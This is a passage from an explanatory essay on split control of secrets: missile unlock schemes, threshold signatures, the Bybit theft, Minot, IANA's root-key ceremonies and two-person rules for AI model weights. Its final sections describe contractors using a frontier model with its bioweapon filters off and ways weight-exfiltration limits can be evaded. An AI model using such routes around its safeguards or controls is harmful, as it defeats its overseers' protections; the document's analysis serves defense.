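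In a second paper, *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons considers the loss of a headquarters, using the example of a missile battery with a dozen officers. In peacetime, only headquarters should be able to unlock the missiles, even if all 12 officers conspire. In a crisis, headquarters wants any two officers to be able to launch in case an attack destroys headquarters. If it waited until the crisis to send out shares, it would have to get 12 secret messages through crowded and perhaps damaged networks. So Simmons wants the officers to have their shares beforehand, and headquarters to activate them with one more number.

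The simplest way to do this uses the line again. Suppose the 12 officers hold 2-of-12 shares of the number 42, and the missiles' code is 80. Headquarters keeps the difference, 38. The officers can recover 42 together, but they learn nothing about the code from it. Once headquarters sends 38, any two officers can recover 42 and add 38 to get the code. An enemy who overhears 38 learns nothing about the code unless two officers help.

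If the crisis passes, the officers still know the activating number. Simmons therefore wanted the missiles' code to change after every alert, either with the date or when someone entered a recall order at the missile. Entering the order would also produce a number that the battery could send to headquarters as proof of the recall. Simmons later spent years trying to work out how to relock weapons after part of an arsenal had been used, but told Sandia Lab News that he "was unsuccessful."

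No public document shows that any country has used secret sharing with nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Command and Control* calls two-of-n control the typical military application but names no system that uses it. Simmons offered the missile battery only as a plausible example. The Russian briefcases that Time described in 1992, two of which were enough, amount to 2-of-3 control. But ordinary electronics can enforce that rule, or count the Minuteman votes, without secret sharing.

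### Rebuilding a key and signing without one

Secret sharing protects a key in storage, but someone has to put the key back together to use it. In Shamir's example of a company, three executives insert magnetic cards into a machine, which rebuilds the signing key, signs the check and destroys the key. He argues that the machine needs no protection against inspection because it contains no secret between uses. It does need protection against alteration, because anyone who changed it to save a copy of the key would have the whole key after one check and would no longer need the executives.

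*Threshold signing* removes this moment of exposure. Each holder uses a share to compute part of a signature, and a machine combines the parts without having the key. In a toy version, signing means multiplying a message number by the key, again modulo 97. For message 10 and key 42, the signature is the remainder of 420, which is 32. Ann multiplies 10 by her share of 5 and sends 50. Carla multiplies 10 by her share of 28 and sends the remainder of 280, which is 86. The machine then finds where the line crosses the axis, as before, but using 50 and 86. This gives the signature, 32, without anyone having calculated the key.

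The toy example isn't secure, since anyone can divide 50 by 10 to find Ann's share. Real schemes use calculations that are impractical to reverse. They can also create the key without any one person knowing it at the start. Each holder picks a random line and gives every other holder a point on it. Each then adds up the points received. The sums lie on a new line that nobody chose, and its crossing point is the key.

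Standards for threshold signing have arrived slowly. In June 2024 the Internet Research Task Force published a specification for FROST, a threshold scheme that produces a widely used type of signature. In March 2025 NIST issued a second draft of a call for threshold schemes, which invites designers to submit candidates for study but does not set a standard.

Keys for post-quantum signatures, which are designed to resist quantum computers, are harder to divide. With ML-DSA, which NIST standardized in August 2024, the signer makes a trial signature, tests whether it would leak information about the key, and starts again if it would. This is easy for one computer, but holders of shares have to run the test together without revealing their trial values to each other. Researchers have published threshold versions for small groups, but they are more complicated than those for older signatures.

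Anyone who controls the device that checks the signatures has a simpler option: give each holder a complete signing key and have the device require valid signatures from any three of five holders. This works with every kind of signature, including post-quantum ones, and records who approved. But the device must store five public keys, keep them up to date and count the signatures correctly. A threshold signature looks like any other signature, so the device needs only one public key, but the signature may not show which holders took part.

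### How many holders

Suppose that a decision has to be made in ten minutes, that each holder is reachable in that time with probability 0.8, and that each has a 1% chance of being corrupt. If the holders are independent of each other, the trade looks like this:

| Scheme | Chance of reaching enough holders | Chance that enough are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 80% | 1 in 100 |
| 3-of-3 | 51% | 1 in a million |
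| 2-of-3 | 90% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 3-of-5 | 94% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4-of-7 | 97% | 3 in 10 million |
| 5-of-7 | 85% | 2 in a billion |

The 2-of-3 figure, for example, adds the chance that all three are reachable, 0.512, to the chance that exactly two are, 0.384.

Requiring every holder to take part is a poor choice when time is short, since a 3-of-3 scheme fails almost half the time. Shamir recommended making the number of holders one less than twice the threshold, which gives 2-of-3, 3-of-5 and 4-of-7. With these figures, each larger scheme in that series is more available and harder to misuse, but it requires finding, vetting and equipping more people.

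The best threshold depends on how long a decision can wait. If it can wait an hour, and each holder is then reachable with probability 0.95, a 5-of-7 scheme can reach enough holders 99.6% of the time. An organization could sensibly use a low threshold for urgent actions that do little harm and a high one for dangerous actions that can wait.

All these figures assume that holders fail independently, and the corruption column is especially sensitive to that assumption. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that every holder is compromised at once by a single event, such as an attack on software they all use. The risk for 3-of-5 then rises from 1 in 100,000 to slightly more than 1 in 1,000, and 5-of-7 is hardly any better, because adding holders can't bring the risk below that of the shared event.

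The designer of a 3-of-5 scheme should ensure that no single program, supplier, building or manager can compromise three holders. The failure of any one of these also should not put three holders out of reach, because the remaining two could not act. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a less obvious case, in which a commander dies and the deputy, who already has one share, inherits another. The rules for replacing people have to prevent one person from ending up with two shares.

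### An election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptography, lost the results of a 2025 election because decrypting them required every key holder to contribute. According to heise online's *WTF*, members voted electronically for about a month to fill seven posts. The votes were encrypted, and three trustees each held part of the key material needed to decrypt the results.

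The society explained in a statement that it required all three trustees so that no two could work out individual votes or decide the outcome by themselves (reproduced in Gutmann, 2025, *When your security is too secure*). Then one trustee irretrievably lost a key. The other two could do nothing without it, so the society had to hold the election again.

If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 election, which needs every key, fails about 3% of the time. With 2-of-3, where any two keys are enough, the chance is about 3 in 10,000. This matches the table's figure for corruption because it takes two lost keys to block the scheme and two corrupt holders to break it.

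Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the IACR chose a 2-of-3 threshold for the new vote. Readers of his post objected that any two trustees could now collude, which the old rule had prevented. One suggested 3-of-5, which seems better because misusing the key would still take three people, and the election would survive the loss of two shares.

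The Pentagon could replace a president's lost card in minutes, but the IACR could not decrypt its votes with a new key, because they had been encrypted for the old one. Holders can replace a lost signing key if the devices that check signatures have a safe way to accept the new one. A rehearsal with a dummy ballot before the election would have revealed a key that was already missing, but not one lost during the month of voting.

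Shares are also hard to memorize. Simmons estimated that a share strong enough for long-term use would be a random string of about 20 letters and digits, which only a stage memory expert could recall. So holders store their shares on cards, computers or paper, which they then have to keep safe.

### Three approvals for a disguised transaction

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest such theft on record. The money was in a "cold wallet", whose signing keys stay offline. At least three people approved the transfer to the thieves, the minimum required for any transaction according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025).

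Bybit used wallet software called Safe, and all its signers viewed transactions on the same Safe web page. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that the security firm Sygnia found the attackers had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer. From there they planted malicious code aimed specifically at Bybit's signers.

The page showed the signers what looked like a routine transaction, while their signing devices received a different one. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that the hidden transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet and enforced its rule about multiple signatures. Once their own version was in place, the attackers could empty the wallet without further approval from the signers.

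The thieves deceived the signers, so they didn't need to steal a signing key or forge a signature. A 5-of-7 rule would not have stopped them if all seven signers had relied on the same page. Threshold signing would also have failed, because it protects the key but not the signer's understanding of the message. In the table's terms, the chance of deceiving three signers was close to the chance of deceiving one.

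The signers had one separate source of information, the small hardware device that held each key. According to an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they approved the transaction without checking its full details there. The equipment was partly to blame. Trail of Bits cites the limitations of "blind signing", in which the signer approves data that the device can't display in readable form. Telling people to check a screen does little good if it shows only a long string of characters.

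A better arrangement would give signers software from different suppliers to translate the raw transaction into plain words. They could then compare the results by telephone before signing. If three signatures are enough, no more than two signers should depend on the same program, because attackers need to deceive only three. Any transaction that changes the approval rules could also require more signatures and a day's delay. Bybit's signers would then have had time to discover that they had approved replacing the wallet's program when they thought they were moving money.

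### Five checks on one flight

In 2007 a bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that nobody knew were aboard. The cruise missiles under its wing were supposed to carry dummy warheads. The nuclear warheads were missing for 36 hours. For nine of those hours, the aircraft stood unguarded after landing, until a ground crew came to unload it and found that the warheads were live.

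*Nuclear Command and Control* lists the steps that should have caught the mistake:

- Handlers in the storage area checked the missiles against a schedule, but it was out of date.
- The crew collecting the missiles should have waited for an inspection to finish, and did not.
- The crew inspecting them didn't look through the small windows that show whether a warhead is real.
- The driver called in the identification numbers, but nobody at the control center checked them.
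- The navigator didn't look at the wing with the live missiles.

Five independent checks that each miss a mistake one time in ten should all miss it only once in 100,000. The chapter uses Minot to show why that estimate is too optimistic. People put less effort into a check when they know that others will also check, or already have. The airmen had also replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist, so the same slack habits affected several steps at once.

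Even a little shared slackness makes the calculation far too optimistic. Suppose, with invented figures, that a unit is slack 5% of the time, and that each check then misses half of all mistakes. The chance that a mistake occurs in a slack period and gets past all five checks is about 1 in 640, more than 150 times the original estimate. A sixth check of the same kind would only halve that chance.

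The Minot checks also differed from a threshold scheme because skipping one didn't stop the missiles from moving to the next step. In a threshold scheme, the key stays out of reach if a needed share is missing. Requiring a signature for each check would fix this, but a busy airman could still sign without looking, much as Bybit's signers did.

A better check would require information that a person can get only by looking, such as a marking visible through the window on the warhead. The numbers the driver called in were useful. A computer could have compared them with a list of live warheads and kept the gate shut until they matched the order. But someone would have had to keep that list current, and the schedule in the storage area was already out of date.

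## The key ceremonies that protect the internet's root signing key

The people who use the internet's root signing key follow a published script, on camera, in front of witnesses who can interrupt them, whereas the airmen at Minot had an informal checklist. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the key. IANA belongs to an affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names.

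### What the key signs

The Domain Name System turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. The root zone, at the top of the system, lists where to find the servers for .org, .uk and every other ending. Internet providers and other organizations run *resolvers*, which look up names for users. Originally, a resolver could not tell a genuine answer from a forged one. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, and each level's signatures confirm the key of the level below. The root's signatures confirm the key for .org, and .org's confirm the key for example.org. No level above the root can confirm the root's own key, so a resolver needs the public half of that key in advance.

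IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) explains that the root has two signing keys. The root key signs only a short list of keys, which includes the zone key. The company Verisign uses the zone key to sign the root zone every day and replaces it every quarter. Because the daily signing uses the zone key, the root key can stay in a safe between ceremonies. Nobody may have a role in the custody of both keys.

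A thief with the root key could sign their own zone key and use it to sign a false root zone. They would still have to deliver its false answers to victims, perhaps by controlling a network connection, because the genuine servers would keep giving correct answers.

Losing the key would have no effect at first, but once the last signatures expired, every resolver that checks signatures would reject the root's answers. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) record that the organization expected "widespread DNS resolution failure globally" from July if it could not hold the ceremony planned for that April.

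### One ceremony from start to finish

IANA usually holds four ceremonies a year at two sites with equivalent equipment, one in El Segundo, California, and one in Culpeper, Virginia. Before each ceremony, Verisign creates the zone keys for a coming quarter and sends IANA a request to sign their public halves.

At the site, a ceremony administrator and an internal witness together open the safe room. The room contains two safes, each with its own controllers. One holds a laptop and the *hardware security modules*, which are tamper-resistant devices that store the root key and make signatures internally. The key leaves a module only in encrypted form, for backup. The other safe holds deposit boxes with the smart cards that switch a module on.

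Volunteers called crypto officers control the cards. Each site has seven, none of them affiliated with ICANN, IANA or Verisign, and three must take part in a ceremony. An officer takes home only the metal key to a deposit box. The card stays in the box, in a numbered bag that shows if anyone has opened it. The box is in a safe inside a guarded room, so robbing an officer would be less useful to a thief than robbing a president, who might be carrying a working code.

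The laptop has no network connection, so the administrator brings in Verisign's request on a removable drive. Before signing, IANA and Verisign compare a short fingerprint of the request by telephone or another separate route. This comparison, which Bybit's signers did not have, would expose a request altered on the way. The officers' cards then go into the module one at a time. The module signs nine lists of keys, each for a ten-day slot in the quarter, and the officers stay until the module is off again.

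Each card also needs a PIN, which IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires to be 11223344 on every card. The protection comes from the cards, boxes and safes. The PIN is nominal, like the zeros on the Minuteman panels, but nobody could mistake it for a safeguard because the policy is public.

Kim Davies (2020), who runs IANA, explains in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that a script sets out every step of the ceremony. Staff may depart from the script if witnesses see the change and someone records it as an exception. IANA streams the ceremony live and afterwards posts the video, the script and the software. It reviews its logs after each ceremony and keeps them for at least eleven years. An outside accounting firm audits the whole operation every year, and IANA (2026) reported that the audit for the year to November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without an audit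 exception.

### The shares for recovery

If every module failed, IANA would need the encrypted backups of the root key that its staff keep in the equipment safes. Another seven volunteers hold shares of the key that decrypts those backups, and five of them must take part, so neither the staff nor the volunteers can recover the root key alone.

Losing three shares would make the backups unreadable. Every holder has to prove each year that they still have their share. Pentagon officials kept postponing the same check on the president's card. The higher threshold makes sense because IANA needs the share holders only after a disaster, while it needs crypto officers every quarter.

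### How much collusion it would take

IANA designed the system so that, if 5% of the people involved were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to misuse the key would be less than one in a million. The figure is easy to check for an ordinary signing:

| Barrier | Who must take part | Chance that enough of them are dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Safe room | The administrator and the internal witness | 1 in 400 |
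| Two safes | One of two controllers for each safe | About 1 in 105 |
| Signing module | Three of seven crypto officers | About 1 in 266 |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 1 in 11 million. The calculation assumes that one person's dishonesty doesn't make another's more likely, although the staff share an employer, and that nobody breaks a lock.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes, on film, if the officers cannot come in time. Four dishonest employees could drill them open without the officers and without filming it. On the figures above, the chance that four dishonest people hold the right jobs is about 1 in 42,000.

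However, they would leave damaged boxes behind. Davies says the design mainly guards against *undetected* access, because IANA can replace the key if it discovers a break-in. The officers' cards therefore do less to stop a determined group of insiders than to ensure that others find out. Detection is a reasonable aim for a replaceable key but would be a poor one for a nuclear weapon, because discovering an unauthorized launch does not undo it.

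### The safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, technicians were replacing the locks on the safes. One lock accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move. Davies (2020) announced in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* that the ceremony was postponed and might move to Virginia.

A locksmith drilled into the safe for about 20 hours over two days, setting off some of the lock's defenses against burglars. At first the staff could not be sure the lock was at fault, because a controller might have forgotten the combination. Davies worried about the locksmith's stamina and about tempers in a small, windowless room.

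The crypto officers' schedules were another difficulty, because they had traveled from around the world and planned to stay only two days. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written by one of them, says that three were able to stay longer, which was exactly the number required. They held the ceremony on the evening of 15 February (already the 16th in universal time), four days late by IANA's count.

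Internet users noticed nothing, because the signatures were for the quarter starting on 1 April, more than six weeks away. With that much time, IANA could rely on a locksmith and a second site instead of a spare lock like the one on a submarine's safe.

### The ceremony without its key holders

The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April 2020, and by March the pandemic had stopped most travel. ICANN's board considered four options:

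- Hold the ceremony as planned.
- Use only people based in the United States. Three of Culpeper's seven officers lived there, so one illness would have stopped it.
- Hold it in El Segundo with local staff, and have the officers take part remotely.
- Stop signing the root zone, and ask resolver operators everywhere to turn off their checks.

The last option risked widespread failures because ICANN could not make every operator act in time. The board approved the whole sequence on 16 April, and IANA used the third option.

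The ceremony needed credentials from three of El Segundo's seven officers. Four sent theirs, each to a different employee in the Los Angeles area. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, only seven people were in the facility. The officers watched over a private video link and could object at any point, while the public watched the usual stream.

Sergey Myasoedov had warned on a mailing list in March that using the officers' credentials in their absence would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. His concern was reasonable, because the three-of-seven rule exists so that ICANN's staff cannot use the key alone, and for one day the staff had all the credentials. The officers could still have raised the alarm, but they could no longer withhold their cards. ICANN openly accepted this after consulting the officers, its auditor and several technical groups,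 which was probably the best it could do in the time.

The run of clean audits includes 2020. An audit tests whether an organization followed its written rules, and IANA had changed its rules on 6 April to allow the new procedure.

### Signing in advance

IANA also signed nine months of key lists at that ceremony instead of three. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, the next ceremony took place in February 2021 and also covered nine months. IANA therefore held only one ceremony between April 2020 and October 2021, instead of the usual five or so.

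IANA routinely does some signing in advance and must hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter begins. Each signature lasts 21 days and a new one takes over every ten, so consecutive signatures always overlap. Verisign can publish each list on the scheduled day without anyone using the root key.

Those 33 days are also the margin if the key is lost, because custodians would discover the loss at the next ceremony at the latest. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) allows 48 hours to create an interim key and requires 30 days' notice to resolver operators, for a total of 32 days. In the worst case, that leaves about one day, plus any remaining overlap in the last signature.

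Signing further ahead is risky because nobody can cancel a signature once it exists. Suppose that in August 2020 a thief had stolen the zone key meant for early 2021. Normally IANA would not yet have signed that key, and Verisign could have submitted a different one, but this time IANA had already signed it. A thief who also obtained those signatures could have given victims a false root zone from January until the signatures expired in April. Only replacing the root key itself would have made them worthless sooner.

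Two precautions made this less likely. IANA kept the later signatures in secure storage and released them to Verisign a quarter at a time, so a thief would have had to steal from both organizations. Each signature was also valid only for its own three weeks. IANA normally allows no signature to expire more than 180 days ahead, but by the published schedule, the last one made in April 2020 expired almost a year later.

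The signatures expire automatically, unlike an unlock code that a president has released too early. Expiry is workable for resolvers because they can fetch a fresh signature at any time, whereas a submarine under attack might not be able to get a new code.

### Replacing the root key

To replace the key, IANA has to change what resolvers around the world trust, and it controls almost none of them. Most resolvers can learn a new key automatically. IANA publishes the new key in the root zone, signed with the old one, and a resolver that sees it there for 30 days begins to trust it. If the old key is lost, it can't sign the new one, so operators have to install the new key by hand.

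IANA planned the first change of the root key for October 2017. Shortly before then, resolvers had gained a way to report which root keys they trusted, and early reports suggested that many were not ready. ICANN postponed the change for a year, according to BTW Media's *ICANN made the DNSSEC root key rollover a public test*. The change went ahead on 11 October 2018, and operators quickly fixed the few problems that followed.

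The second change took much longer than the three years originally planned. First the pandemic disrupted the ceremonies. Then IANA generated a successor key in April 2023, but abandoned it when it switched to a new type of hardware security module, and generated another on the new equipment a year later. The new key appeared in the root zone in January 2025. By July 2026, ICANN said that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had accepted it. This was encouraging, though the resolvers that don't report may also be the ones that nobody updates.

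The new key began signing on 11 October 2026, as planned. Four days later ICANN announced that the change was complete and that it was looking into reports that some systems were affected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a bulletin from Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found two such reports in user forums. One administrator said that servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed names and that mail was piling up. The other report was about a router whose built-in software had only the old key. The large public resolvers run by Google and Cloudflare were working normally.

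IANA can still go back to the old key, which it is keeping until the change has settled. According to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, IANA will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root zone on 22 March. At a ceremony in April, IANA plans to delete the old key from its equipment, and the next day to generate a successor that uses a different signature algorithm.

IANA now wants to change the key about every three years and to publish each new one roughly two years before it is needed. Most resolvers would then already trust a spare if the active key were lost or stolen. But a spare kept in the same safes might be lost or stolen too. Davies pointed out in 2020 that a standby key should not be lost or compromised along with the active one, which would mean storing it in another place or another way.

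### Openness and time

ICANN has to earn the trust of resolver operators, who choose whether to check signatures against the root key and can turn the checks off if they stop trusting it. It earns that trust by letting them watch the key ceremonies. Nuclear custodians don't have to convince outsiders that their codes are safe, because crews accept a matching authenticator on their service's orders.

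IANA keeps future signatures and some of its security measures confidential, and viewers of the stream can't see inside a module or know what happens between ceremonies. Attackers can also learn from the published details where the key is and when people will use it. Still, a published script would have made the Minuteman missiles' all-zero codes very hard to hide for 15 years, since any outsider could have asked why the crew never dialed in a code.

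Witnesses can follow a root ceremony because the key is used only to sign a list of keys. They need to check that the list contains the keys Verisign sent, but they don't have to judge whether signing it is wise.

The ceremonies are also slow. Planning starts six months ahead, the calendar is public, and IANA's policy requires only that it be able to hold one at 30 days' notice. Spreading the officers around the world makes collusion harder, but in 2020 it nearly stopped the signing. Even the emergency plan allows 48 hours for an interim key, 288 times as long as the ten minutes a president might have.

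## Two-person authorization for the weights of frontier AI models

The internet's root key stays offline in a safe for most of the year. The weights of a large AI model must also be protected from theft, but computers use them constantly. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. Anyone with a copy, suitable computers and the model's basic design can run the model. Several proposals would therefore require at least two people to approve access to the weights, and at least one AI company says it already has such a rule.

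### Why a stolen copy stays stolen

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost and could run the model without the company's monitoring or restrictions. RAND estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words.

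Custodians can replace a stolen nuclear code, which makes the stolen one useless. If someone steals a model's weights, the company can change the encryption key on its own copy or train a better model, but the stolen copy keeps working. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

The size of model weights helps defenders. A person can memorize a code, but the largest models take up a terabyte or more. A limit on outgoing data can slow a thief down, since copying a terabyte at ten megabytes a second takes about 28 hours. A company can also keep its weights in one place, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, as RAND observes in a follow-up to its 2024 study.

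Custodians of weights can also be stricter than nuclear custodians about preventing unauthorized use, even if that sometimes blocks authorized use. A researcher who can't get at the weights starts an experiment late, whereas a missile crew that can't get its code may leave the country unable to retaliate.

Researchers who retrain a model or study its internal workings need access to its weights, as do engineers who copy it to new data centers. Customers don't, because they only send text and get text back. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives its users the full weights. According to *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

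### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should also stop opportunistic attackers. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, level 4 adds routine operations by leading spy agencies, and level 5 adds most of the top-priority operations by the most capable states. Keeping weights on a laptop would not meet level 2.

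Approval by several people begins at level 3, along with the threat from insiders. From there on, RAND combines rules about people with limits built into machines:

| Level | Approval and supervision by people | Technical limits on reading or removing weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; several, including a senior executive, approve each new full copy | Software that lets researchers use the weights without reading them |
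| 4 | Changes to the code that handles weights wait at least 24 hours, so that others can object | Cables that cap outgoing data; chips that keep the weights encrypted outside a protected area |
| 5 | Nobody works on the system alone; several people approve anything that leaves the isolated network | Devices that can run or adjust the model but cannot output its weights |

At level 3, RAND also caps the number of people with each kind of access. Up to 100 may run their own programs on the weights with limited output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Permissions expire unless someone renews them. RAND says nobody should be able to bypass the second approval, for example with a "force submit" button or by opening the files directly. Such a bypass would make the rule a formality, just as the zeros on the Minuteman panels made the unlock code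 a formality.

The experts' estimates show why RAND doesn't rely on approvals alone. They give a criminal syndicate a 60 to 80% chance of succeeding through bribery, and a top state more than 80%. If an attacker has a 70% chance of corrupting one necessary person, the chance of corrupting two is still 49%, assuming the attempts are independent. A second approver helps far more against employees who act on their own. If one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights, the chance that two employees chosen at random both would is one in a million.

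Limits on outgoing data don't depend on anyone's honesty, but they have to be set carefully. RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out a gigabyte a month, with at most 50 such accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte of weights, but all 50 together would need 20 months. Their combined quota would be 60% of the weights each year, far above the 1% that RAND gives as an example of a safe total. A thief could also use less than the full file, because RAND warns that a model still works fairly well with only four bits per weight. If the original uses 16, a usable copy is 250 gigabytes, and the 50 accounts could remove it in five months. The level 4 cap, about 5% of the weights a year over all connections, would extend that to five years.

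For level 5, RAND calls for storing the weights in a tamper-resistant device, similar to the modules that hold the internet's root key but larger. The device would answer queries and allow limited retraining, but it would have no command for reading out the weights. No such device existed in 2024, and RAND considered level 5 impossible at the time.

RAND's level 5 also forbids any backup method for recovering the keys that protect the weights. If the holders lose a key, the data it protects "are lost forever". This removes a route thieves might use, but one mistake could then leave a company without a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A 3-of-5 threshold scheme would reduce that danger without adding a separate recovery system for thieves to attack.

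At level 4, RAND borrows directly from nuclear custody on one point, recommending that people with direct access to the weights go through a screening program comparable to the one that certifies Americans for work with nuclear weapons.

The experts disagreed most about the higher levels. Some said weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, while others thought restricting access that much was unnecessary or unworkable. They agreed much more on *confidential computing*, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read.

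### The draft standard for the highest level

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, called for a national effort to reach that level. A nonprofit task force founded in March 2025 has since written a first draft of the detailed requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The requirements are designed to address an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and are meant to let companies reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but this doesn't mean they endorse it.

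The rules require two approvers for critical operations on protected models, though each company decides which operations count as critical. For operations involving weights, at least one approver must come from the most heavily vetted of five groups of staff. Two authorized people must be in the secure areas at all times. Companies may enforce the approvals by splitting a cryptographic key or by using software that blocks the operation until both people approve. Vetting is the weak point because a private company can't investigate its staff as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether level 5 is possible without government help.

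The other half of the design is meant to make the weights unreadable even to the approvers. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks that run only tested and signed programs. Nobody could run commands interactively there. The AI chips would decrypt the weights internally and block the host computer from reading the chips' memory.

Today's chips fall short of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the host's processor, and commercial designs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks on the chip. They also describe an attack that combines individually permitted operations. For example, one approved program might copy some weights into a work area, and another might send out that area's contents. A reviewer who looked at either program alone might see nothing wrong.

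Even with better hardware, people would still have to guard the signing key. If an enclave runs any program with a valid signature, whoever controls the key can make it run one that leaks the weights. Two-person approval is then most valuable for signing programs, which happens less often than using the weights.

### What Anthropic says it does

In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described how it protects model weights in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. Anthropic defines its own safety levels, which don't correspond exactly to RAND's. An employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limits the data leaving the systems that hold weights, though it called those limits preliminary.

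These statements describe controls already in use, but they come from the company itself. Anthropic reported that outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements, which it didn't list. It also holds several general security certifications that require audits. Neither the review nor the certifications show how often the second person refuses a request. Anthropic acknowledged that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. These matter a great deal because a two-person rule works only if nobody can get around it.

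The 2025 standard did not cover the employees whom two-party approval most directly restrains. Its scope included "basic" insiders, defined as employees who have no access to systems that handle weights and can't request any, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have access or can request it. Within that scope, the rule mainly helps against an outsider who takes over an employee's account, because the outsider would still need the physical key and a second person.

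*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* interpreted Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment to withstand corporate espionage teams, and doubted that the company was keeping it. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. According to the commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including chief executives, naming RAND's level 4. That recommendation does not show that Anthropic itself has reached level 4.

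Anthropic (2026) gave its latest position in an October update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*:

| Control | Reported as done | Still planned |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated networks | A prototype of the main research workflows | Running models in isolated environments "in the near future" |
| Checking outputs | A prototype that tests whether output came from a particular set of weights | Higher assurance that nobody has altered the output |
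| Monitoring | Signing of all internal model output | Central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 |
| General hardening | Some controls from the isolated-network project entering use | Most of a list of security improvements by July 2027 |

The isolated prototype did not focus on matching physical security, so it might be much less protected than "isolated" suggests.

### What a 2026 incident tested

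The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's programming interface. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. An outsider told Anthropic in April 2026, and it closed the route that day, but the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights. Two-person approval for copying weights would not have stopped the contractors, because they could use the model without a copy.

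A direct test would have someone try to steal the weights. RAND's level 3 includes giving an outside team real employee credentials, and level 4 includes software inside the protected system that keeps trying to send data out. Anthropic published a strong result from automated attacks in October 2026, but those attacks tested its biological weapons filters. Without direct tests, the absence of known thefts is weak evidence of security, because a thief can copy the weights without removing the original.

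### Delay, habit and AI agents

Researchers will probably complain first about waiting for approvals. If 50 researchers each ask for access four times a day and wait 15 minutes each time, together they lose 50 hours a day, the working time of about six people. If one approval lasted all day, they would lose a quarter as much time, but someone who hijacked an approved account could use it for longer.

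The better remedy is to require approval for fewer tasks. RAND describes software that lets a researcher retrain a model by sending in data and getting back limited results, without seeing the weights. The company would then require two approvals only for unusual work, such as making a full copy of the weights. The 24-hour wait would apply only to changes to the code that controls access.

The strictest proposals would still hamper developers' work. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each enclave to one building and require encrypted disks for large transfers between enclaves. They accept that this might rule out training one model across several distant sites. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had run test workloads in its prototype to find out how much productivity it would lose, though it didn't publish the figure.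 Its plan to run some models in isolation suggests that the loss is tolerable for at least part of the work.

Colleagues may also approve each other's requests by habit. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, an approver who accepts every request without reading it is right 99.99% of the time, and honest colleagues will appreciate the speed. The airmen at Minot and the signers at Bybit showed that several checks can provide little protection when nobody looks closely.

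Rotating the approvers, as NIST suggests, makes it harder for two people to collude, but it doesn't make either of them read requests more carefully. A company could test how carefully they read by planting false requests. If approvers accept 80% of bad requests, they will almost certainly approve at least one of ten planted ones. If they accept only 20%, the chance is still 89%. Knowing that any request might be a test would also give approvers a reason to read each one.

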